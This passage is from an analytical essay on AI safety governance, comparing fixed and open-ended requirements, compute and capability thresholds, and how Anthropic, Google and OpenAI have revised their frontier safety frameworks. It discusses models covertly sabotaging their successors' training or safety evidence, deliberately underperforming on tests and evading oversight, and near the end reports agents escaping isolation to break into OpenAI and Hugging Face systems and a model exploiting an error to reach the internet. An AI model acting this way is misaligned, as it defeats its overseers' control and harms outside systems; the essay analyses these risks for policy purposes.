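Quarterly revision is fast enough to limit the damage from outdated tests. At METR's current rate, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months. But quarterly revision also gives up some of the advantages of fixed requirements. A company planning a product over a year can't know which tests it will have to pass at the end, and an auditor can't easily compare this year's certificate with last year's. A small business may find it hard to keep up. A single company can revise its standard this often partly because it doesn't need the votes of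 national standards bodies, but those votes also give other interests a chance to object.

The choice between specific and abstract requirements is hardest when a document must use only one kind. If it can use both, its writers can revise the tests often and leave the limits on harm unchanged, since those go out of date more slowly.

### When does a fixed requirement repay its cost?

Kaplow compares the costs of fixed and open-ended requirements. Fixed requirements typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out their content in advance. Open-ended requirements tend to cost more afterwards, because people must interpret them when deciding how to act, and a court or other adjudicator must interpret them again when judging their actions. People are also more likely to follow a fixed requirement if they can find out cheaply how it applies to them.

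The comparison therefore depends on how often people will use the requirement. Let W be the extra cost of writing a fixed requirement, A the extra cost each time people apply an open-ended one, and N the number of uses before the fixed requirement goes out of date. If both lead to equally good decisions, the fixed requirement is cheaper when:

N × A > W

For example, a test that costs $2 million to develop and saves $5,000 of expert work per use pays for itself after 400 uses. Ten thousand online shops could reach that number within weeks. Five frontier developers each releasing four models a year would need 20 years, and the test would be obsolete long before then.

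If these costs were all that mattered, a framework should have fixed requirements for common, low-stakes uses and open-ended ones for a handful of frontier models. This is nearly the opposite of what people who worry about catastrophe usually want. But the formula leaves out the cost of a wrong decision, which can easily exceed all the others.

Suppose that open-ended judgement carries an extra chance q, per decision, of a disaster that the fixed test would have prevented, and that the disaster would cost L. The fixed requirement is then worth having when:

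N × (A + qL) > W

Trout and colleagues discuss a catastrophe that does about $100 billion in direct damage. If q were one in a million, qL would be $100,000 per decision. The five developers' 20 releases in one year would then justify spending $2.1 million on the test, slightly more than it costs. So even a tiny improvement in safety can justify a fixed test that developers will use only a few times.

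The same arithmetic can count against the fixed test. If expert judgement would catch dangers that the test misses, q is negative, and the high stakes make the test a bad choice even if it takes no time or money to write. Extreme stakes make it more important to know which form would lead to better decisions, but they don't favour either one. For alignment, there is very little evidence about which form would do so.

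Extreme stakes do affect when the decision has to be made. In Kaplow's account, an open-ended requirement gets its content only after people have acted, such as when a court decides whether they acted reasonably. The threat of a ruling can make companies careful, but a company that has caused a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage, and the ruling can't reverse it. So when a decision is rare and its stakes are extreme, somebody needs to approve or reject the specific case beforehand. The criterion could still be open-ended, such as whether the developer's safety case is convincing. Each review would be expensive, but there would be few of them.

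### Testing both cases on a compute threshold

A compute threshold is a fixed requirement that triggers extra scrutiny when a developer uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. Schuett and colleagues called it the most popular way to decide which models frontier regulation should cover. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, used a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26 for its reporting requirements.

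The threshold is very clear. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The model would be just above the European threshold and well below the American one. Its developer could work this out before training began, which Schuett and colleagues consider important because dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. Two auditors with the same records should get the same answer, and a manager under commercial pressure would have little room for interpretation. The shop would know at once that the rule didn't apply to it.

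The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. As developers improve their algorithms and data, they need less compute to reach the same capability. If, for illustration, the amount halved every year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations today would need less than 10^25 after about three years and four months. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without triggering even the lower threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it responds, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count.

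Progress can make the threshold too broad at the same time. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more companies will train models with more than 10^25 operations, including models far from the frontier. Lowering the threshold to catch efficient, dangerous models would also catch more harmless ones, and raising it would miss more of the dangerous ones. Changing the threshold can't correct both errors, so regulators might eventually need to measure something other than training compute.

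These flaws matter less if the threshold is only a first filter. In the approach that Schuett and colleagues describe, a developer whose model is above the threshold has to carry out an extensive risk assessment, and the results determine whether further requirements apply. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary assessment, while missing a dangerous model could have far worse consequences, so it makes sense to set the threshold low and review it often. The threshold would be a poor way to decide that a model is safe, because a model below it has not been through the assessment.

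### Which requirements should be fixed?

The arguments on both sides are sound for some requirements and weak for others:

| Requirement | Better form | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop work, and how soon to report an incident | Fixed | Commercial pressure is strongest when the duty applies, and better models don't make it obsolete |
| Bans on specific actions, such as large refunds by an agent | Fixed | A monitor can enforce them exactly if it sees and can stop every action |
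| Which models get extra scrutiny | Fixed, with frequent review | Developers need to know in advance, but the measure drifts away from the risk |
| Defences against attackers | Open-ended methods, with a fixed duty to keep testing and repairing | Attackers adapt to any fixed list |
| Evidence that a frontier model is aligned | Open-ended, with a decision before release | Nobody knows the right test, and a catastrophe leaves no chance to correct the decision |

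NIST could have kept alignment evidence open-ended in the AI RMF while setting fixed deadlines for reporting incidents or naming actions that should always stop a release. A lack of scientific knowledge explains why version 1.0 has no alignment test, but not why it leaves these simpler matters to each organisation.

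## Can requirements be tied to what a system can do?

A capability threshold combines the two forms. A developer sets a duty in advance, but it takes effect only when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold would still apply to an equally dangerous model trained with less compute. The drawback is that someone has to test the model, because its training plan doesn't show whether it will reach the threshold.

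The shop could set its own threshold by deciding now that once a helpdesk agent can write working code that alters order records, a member of staff must approve every change the agent makes. The rule isn't tied to a particular model or date, and it places almost no burden on the shop until an agent can do this.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* contains an early official version of the idea. Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards weren't in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, followed this pattern. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*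 counts twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA.

### How does a company set a threshold?

The work has six steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest:

1. The developer describes a route to harm. For example, a few people with ordinary science degrees might use a model to make and release a biological weapon.
2. It names the ability that the route depends on. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines this as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable paths.
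3. It chooses tests for that ability. Google tries to give the model the extra software and computing time that real users are likely to add.
4. It sets a lower level as an early warning, so that work on safeguards can start before a model reaches the threshold.
5. It specifies the safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others limit what people can do with the model, such as filters, monitoring and checks on users.
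6. It decides who judges whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

### What do the current frameworks require?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all follow this outline but fill in the steps very differently. Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, was still its newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was working on a replacement.

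Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems and one concerns automated research. A model reaches the research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely if the trend continues.

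Anthropic explains what "double" means with an example. If developers' computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective scale grows by a factor of 9. At double the rate, two years of growth happen in one, so the factor is 9 × 9 = 81. METR's October estimate for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, includes values below and above double, although METR chose its own baseline. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

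Google has a similar threshold for models that can do the work of any of its teams that improve AI, but the model must cost roughly the same as the staff. A model that could do all of this work at four times the cost might therefore reach Anthropic's threshold but not Google's. Google has another threshold for models whose use has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google had seen no such speed-up by October, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that people remained involved even where models had automated parts of the work.

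OpenAI uses two capability levels for each danger it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented ones. The table gives one threshold from each company.

| Company | Threshold | What has to follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, a published risk report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
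| Google | A model can fully automate any team that improves AI, at comparable cost | A safety case, and security strong enough for level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND | "The appropriate governance function" |
| OpenAI | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight from a board committee |

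OpenAI was the first of the three to act on a threshold this high. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. By 1 September the company had more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, having significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Constantin reports that new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. The threshold changed the conditions of the release but did not prevent it.

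The duties attached to a threshold are not always firm. Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It recommends that a developer at the research threshold make a strong argument that users, thieves, malicious employees and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's promise to delay its own work for the sake of such an argument applies only in certain cases, mainly when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, it promises to match their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

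Anthropic reasons that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This may be right, but it means a model can reach the threshold without triggering the safeguards Anthropic thinks are needed.

### How do they separate misalignment from misuse?

In misuse, a person with bad intentions uses the model's abilities to do harm, so a company can concentrate on who has access. A misaligned model could do harm without such a person, including inside the company that built it. Each framework accounts for this difference to some extent.

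Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to act autonomously and covertly. Such a system meets the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks the threshold applies first to models inside AI companies, which could manipulate their successors' training or the evidence about their own safety.

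At that point Anthropic wants developers to argue that the sabotage won't happen. While the danger is barely plausible, the argument can rest mostly on the model's limited abilities. Later it would also need internal restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

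Google uses a lower tier, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but less than severe. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when it can learn enough about its setting, and get around basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, considering the model's inclinations as well as its abilities. If Google finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

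The distinction also affects where Google's safeguards apply. For misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company. For misalignment and automated research, it also requires them for risky internal uses, such as building the company's own security systems.

OpenAI's framework deals with misalignment less directly. The April 2025 version listed deliberate underperformance on tests, long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research areas, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and evaluations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, pointed out that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model could therefore have become good at evading oversight without reaching any threshold. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a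 companion document for its legal duties, which does cover loss of control.

### How early should the warning come?

A capability threshold is little use if the required safeguards take months to build and a company learns that it needs them only when its system crosses the threshold. How far below the threshold to set an early warning depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how fast capability grows.

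If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in L months. A company that needs L months to build its safeguards should therefore start when capability is smaller than the threshold by that factor:

warning level = threshold × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose a company requires strong safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 32 hours. Horizons double every 3.6 months, and the safeguards take 7.2 months to build, so the warning should come two doublings earlier, at a horizon of 32 × 2^(−2) = 8 hours.

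If horizons actually double every 1.8 months, a model goes from 8 hours to 32 in 3.6 months, half the time the company planned for. To get the full 7.2 months, the company would have had to set the warning at 2 hours. More generally, if a warning is designed to give L months assuming a doubling time of d, and the true doubling time is d′, it gives L × d′/d months.

Two other errors have similar effects. Tests might show only half of a model's true horizon, so a model that seems to be at 8 hours is really at 16. Or the company might test only every 3.6 months, and a model might pass 8 hours the day after a test.

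| What goes wrong | Time left when the company learns of the warning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 months |
| Horizons double every 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
| Tests show half the true horizon | 3.6 months |
| The company tests every 3.6 months, with the worst timing | 3.6 months |
| All three | None: the model passed the threshold 1.8 months earlier |

None of the three companies defines its thresholds by time horizon, but the example shows how little time there can be between a warning and a threshold. Public models now reach 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A company with this policy would already be well past its warning and, at the current rate, would reach its threshold in less than a month. Capability also rises in jumps, as developers finish new models, so one model could be below the warning and the next above the threshold.

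Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels as a warning, because a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for this safety buffer, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. It may also update a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but the company making that judgement also wants to release the model.

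Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer, measured by the scale of training. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It then replaced the number with informal estimates. The formula has the same weakness, because its result is only as accurate as the estimates of L and d. It is still useful for checking a plan, because outsiders can work out whether a company's warning is early enough if the company states both numbers.

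The Astra case gives a rough idea of L in practice. The release came four weeks after OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. OpenAI may have moved this quickly because much of the work was already under way. A company starting from nothing would need a longer warning.

### How complete are the frameworks?

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives reasons for each of the 780 scores and, where possible, a supporting quotation.

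Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
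| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit. Copying would help less with analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds and linking them to safeguards, because even the best practices available covered only 39% of what the criteria require.

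Three weaknesses were common across the industry. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often because they relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Their measures against loss of control were mostly descriptions of research they hoped to do.

Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, so low scores don't prove that the companies behave badly. A company that does more than it promises would score too low, and one that ignores its promises would score too high. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The criteria come from their own organisation, SaferAI, and a company might fairly argue that a practice from nuclear power doesn't suit software that changes every few months. The results also predate the current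 Anthropic and Google frameworks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's update, welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security, but considers the new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### Can tests miss what a model can do?

A capability threshold depends on tests, and tests can easily understate ability. The tester may give a model one attempt when a real attacker would make many. If a model completes a dangerous task 10% of the time, and the attacker can recognise a success, then the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is:

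1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

A tester who counted only first attempts might underestimate what a model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including sampling many answers and choosing the best, although it thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. A model might also underperform on purpose, a possibility that Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon examines in its assessment of weapons risks.

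Companies can respond by changing the burden of proof. They can act once they can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold, rather than waiting for a test to show that it has. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, more than three weeks before it was confident that the model had reached the Critical level. As with a compute threshold, a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed danger.

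Tying requirements to capabilities still takes judgement. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It chose to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That is a sensible way to handle a threshold that is hard to assess, because the duty to report no longer depends on whether a model has reached it.

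For automated research, Google can use evidence besides tests. It can look at whether its own research has sped up, because it assumes that outsiders won't put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does. The same method would be a terrible way to assess weapons risks, because Google would have to wait for an attack to get the evidence.

### What about dangers that nobody has listed?

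A company can't set a threshold for a danger it hasn't thought of. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable threats. To qualify, a threat must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The first version of the framework treated unknown dangers as a separate category. Under the second, as Mowshowitz reads it, OpenAI revises the framework once such dangers become known.

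Companies with similar products can disagree about whether a known dangerous ability needs a threshold at all. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and handles it through other policies, while Google has a critical level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory.

Defenders of thresholds can answer that a list of known dangers is better than none, and that companies can add to it. Google says it is still looking for other areas of severe risk. Its thresholds for AI research also offer some indirect protection, because a model that speeds up research could lead to many other dangers sooner, including ones nobody has named.

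A better remedy is to attach some duties to general capability. Google already compares the performance of new model versions on broad benchmarks to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. A framework could go further and require an open-ended search for new dangers whenever general capability rises by a set amount, such as a doubling of the time horizon. The search might miss something, but the duty would apply even if nobody had identified a specific danger beforehand.

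### What if the safeguards are undefined?

If a threshold has no stated safeguard, a company may know when to worry without knowing what to do. Google warns that it may determine specific safeguards only when a model reaches a level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. Anthropic found that listing controls for future levels was "overly rigid" and now describes the kind of argument a developer should make. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities in April 2025. Its first Critical model arrived less than 17 months later.

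Companies have a good reason to postpone choosing safeguards, since a list of controls written in 2024 would probably be out of date by now. But the time a company spends choosing them is part of L in the warning formula, so a company that postpones the choice needs an earlier warning. Outsiders also can't judge in advance whether a response will be adequate if the company hasn't described it.

Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing two measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the strength of the safeguard. If the danger reaches the first threshold, the company must meet the second or pause. For its coding agent, the shop could require that its approval system block all 1,000 unauthorised changes in a trial. The shop could still replace the approval system with a better one, and anybody could check whether the current one works.

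The frameworks rarely go that far, and some let a company loosen its requirements based on a comparison with rivals. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether another company's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds less danger. This reasoning is sound for one release, but if every company uses it, each can point to the others' weak safeguards while the total risk rises. Anthropic allows similar comparisons, but when they play a major role in a decision to go ahead, it requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

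### Does ability reveal anything about inclination?

A capability threshold can mark the point where alignment starts to matter for a particular disaster. If a model can't carry out sabotage unnoticed, a company doesn't need to know whether it would try to. The threshold is useful while the model remains below it, because evidence that a model can't do something is generally easier to obtain than evidence that it won't. It can't establish that a model is aligned, however, since equally capable models can pursue different goals.

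Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems improves on one based on ability alone by including access and reliance. A threshold based only on test scores would not account for the added danger when a company lets the same model review code or train its successor. A framework could also require a fresh assessment whenever a company gives a model a new kind of access.

Thresholds for severe harm don't cover most everyday misalignment. An agent doesn't need exceptional ability to mark an unresolved complaint as resolved, and no frontier safety framework would require the shop's supplier to fix that.

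Above the threshold, the difficulty is again getting good evidence. Google may accept a model at its stealth level if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would cause significant harm. That is a judgment about alignment, for which there is no agreed test. Anthropic expects the evidence to become harder to trust as capability grows. Once models can automate research, they might produce much of the analysis of their own risks, and Anthropic advises developers to consider carefully whether the models have manipulated that analysis.

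## What have AI companies done with the freedom to revise their own rules?

The companies that set these thresholds can also change them. Since September 2023, Anthropic has published nine versions of its frontier safety framework, Google DeepMind four and OpenAI two. Over the same period, their models became far more capable and competition between them intensified, so the revisions are some of the best evidence of what companies do with flexible rules once following them could be expensive.

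### What did the companies change?

Anthropic publishes a changelog that gives reasons for its revisions, so its record is the easiest to trace. In the table, "tightened" means the company has to do more than before, and "loosened" means it has to do less.

| Company and date | Before | After | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Stronger safeguards for any model able to copy itself and act autonomously | Further tests and faster preparation | Abilities at that level didn't call for the stronger safeguards | Loosened |
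| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full assessment after three months of improvements to a model | After six months | Frequent testing came at the expense of thorough testing | Loosened |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests specified in advance | A reasoned case that the model is far enough below each threshold | The best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand | More open-ended |
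| Anthropic, October 2024 | No threshold for speeding up AI research | A new threshold | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks | Tightened |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is a tracked danger | Not tracked | Other company policies cover it | Loosened |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards don't depend on competitors | OpenAI may adjust them if a competitor releases a risky system without comparable ones | Such a release could change the overall risk | Loosened, with conditions |
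| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | An exploratory threshold | People could misuse models to change beliefs in high-stakes settings | Tightened |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Pause only in certain cases, which depend on competitors | If one company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace | Loosened |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No regular report on overall risk | A published report every three to six months | Transparency and accountability | Tightened |
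| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Thresholds for severe harm only | Lower, tracked levels as well | To cover harm that is significant but less than severe | Tightened |

Several of these changes were sensible responses to experience. Anthropic found, as standards bodies do, that a named test soon becomes outdated. But a reasonable change can become unsuitable as AI progress speeds up. When Anthropic doubled the interval between full assessments to six months, time horizons were doubling about every seven months, so they grew roughly 1.8-fold between assessments. At METR's current rate, they more than triple in that time. Anthropic has since replaced that schedule with regular risk reports, and it also publishes an update when it releases a significantly more capable model.

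Some revisions are hard to classify. In February 2026, a model reached Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. By July, either the model had to be able to replace the company's research staff, or progress had to be already running at twice its earlier rate. The new wording is easier to check, but a model that could double the pace and hadn't yet done so might meet only the February definition. METR's central estimate puts progress at Anthropic at about twice the earlier pace, so such details may determine whether a duty applies.

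Google DeepMind's main changes have mostly added to the list of dangers its framework covers. But its current framework, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, lets the company consider competitors' conduct when deciding what risk is acceptable.

### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In October 2024 it restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic later said the commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same.

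Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with narrower promises to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead or when its competitors are all demonstrably safer. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

In return, Anthropic agreed to publish more. It maintains a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grades its own progress, although it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". In its risk reports, it has to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It also has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, a kind of offsetting that the Future of Life Institute had asked NIST to rule out. An outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic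 must assess any report on a highly capable model if the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change, one of which was competition. If a careful developer paused alone, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could result in "a world that is less safe". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

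Anthropic's other reason was that it couldn't specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. That is a good argument for open-ended wording, but Anthropic could still have kept the pause by promising to stop until it had made a convincing case for safety, by whatever method proved best. It recommends roughly this duty for the industry, so competition must have been the decisive reason.

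Anthropic thus withdrew the promise before anything had forced it to pause, because pausing looked likely to become expensive. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, though a sympathetic reader may still prefer an open revision to a promise that the company expected to break.

Critics could also accuse Anthropic of inconsistency in its revised policy. The company warns there that AI able to automate AI research could make all the other dangers it lists develop very quickly. Yet outside a few cases, it doesn't promise to delay such AI until it meets the safety standard it recommends to the industry.

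Anthropic could reply that a company can consistently believe that everyone should slow down and that slowing down alone would be harmful. This reply is weaker for a company like Anthropic, whose models are among the strongest available to the public, because leading developers set the pace that others try to match. A pause by a developer in last place would hardly affect its rivals. Anthropic has promised to delay when it leads, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will seldom have such evidence while several companies release new models every few months.

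### Can one company afford to slow down alone?

Anthropic's reasoning is an example of the collective-action argument. A costly rule might benefit every company if all of them followed it, yet harm any company that followed it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose that two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, with these invented payoffs (the first company's payoff comes first):

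| | Second company slows | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| **First company slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First company races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the second company does, the first gets one point more by racing. The same is true for the second, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. A promise to slow doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by fining a company that races.

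The outcome could be different if the companies take the danger seriously enough. Suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because winning the race brings a real chance of disaster. Each company would then prefer to slow down if it expected the other to do so. If p is the chance that the other company slows, slowing is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so slowing is better when:

3p > 1 + p, or p > 1/2

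In this version, inspections or shared monitoring could give companies enough evidence about each other to push p above one half, so fines may not be necessary. Anthropic's promise to match the overall safety of its competitors makes more sense here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because it is a promise to be careful if the others are.

The claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe also depends on quantities that Anthropic hasn't estimated. If three companies each added one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and one paused while the others carried on as before, the total would fall from about 3% to 2%. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the others' combined risk by more than half, from 2% to over 3%. This could happen if the paused company had been producing safety research that its rivals relied on, but it isn't obvious that the effect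 would be so large.

Employees of the companies made the collective-action argument in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, two months before the companies' accord with the White House. In the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers write that AI could help create a much better future, but that this is not guaranteed. They note that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warn that capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", they argue, but every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

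According to SmarterX, the signers' one request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask for an immediate pause. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison gives a later count of 1,324. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

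Such broad support suggests that people inside the companies feel the pressure. It is weaker evidence that a company couldn't slow down by itself, because the argument also gives its signers a reason to keep working. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer, and within two months of the statement it stopped work on its most capable models again and withdrew a product. These pauses show that competition leaves a leading company some room to slow down, but they lasted days or weeks, so they don't show that a company could stop for a year.

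OpenAI says the pauses caused a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. OpenAI has proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't settled where the limit should be or what would count as passing the check.

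### Would OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor did?

OpenAI had made its own allowance for competition in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision. Under its framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

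Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the provision included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The conditions do limit when OpenAI can use the provision. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 50%. If attackers can switch to the competitor's model, OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent little harm, so it could relax them without adding much risk. But if OpenAI's model is more capable, relaxing them would give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere, so the provision shouldn't apply.

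Even when OpenAI meets every condition, the provision can lower standards, much as Google's comparisons with rivals can. The condition that OpenAI stay above the competitor's 50% still allows it to drop close to that level. The overall-risk condition is the main protection against this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

The provision still appears to be in force. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still linked to its April 2025 announcement when it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra using the same High and Critical levels, according to a headline summary from EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI has not announced a replacement text or any use of the provision.

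### When did discretion make a company more careful?

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that a company can use its freedom to be more cautious than its rules require. In July, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when its agents got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It delayed a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for success, until 28 August.

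In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it dealt with a configuration error. Monitors had detected a research model exploiting the error to get limited internet access. Pachocki had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

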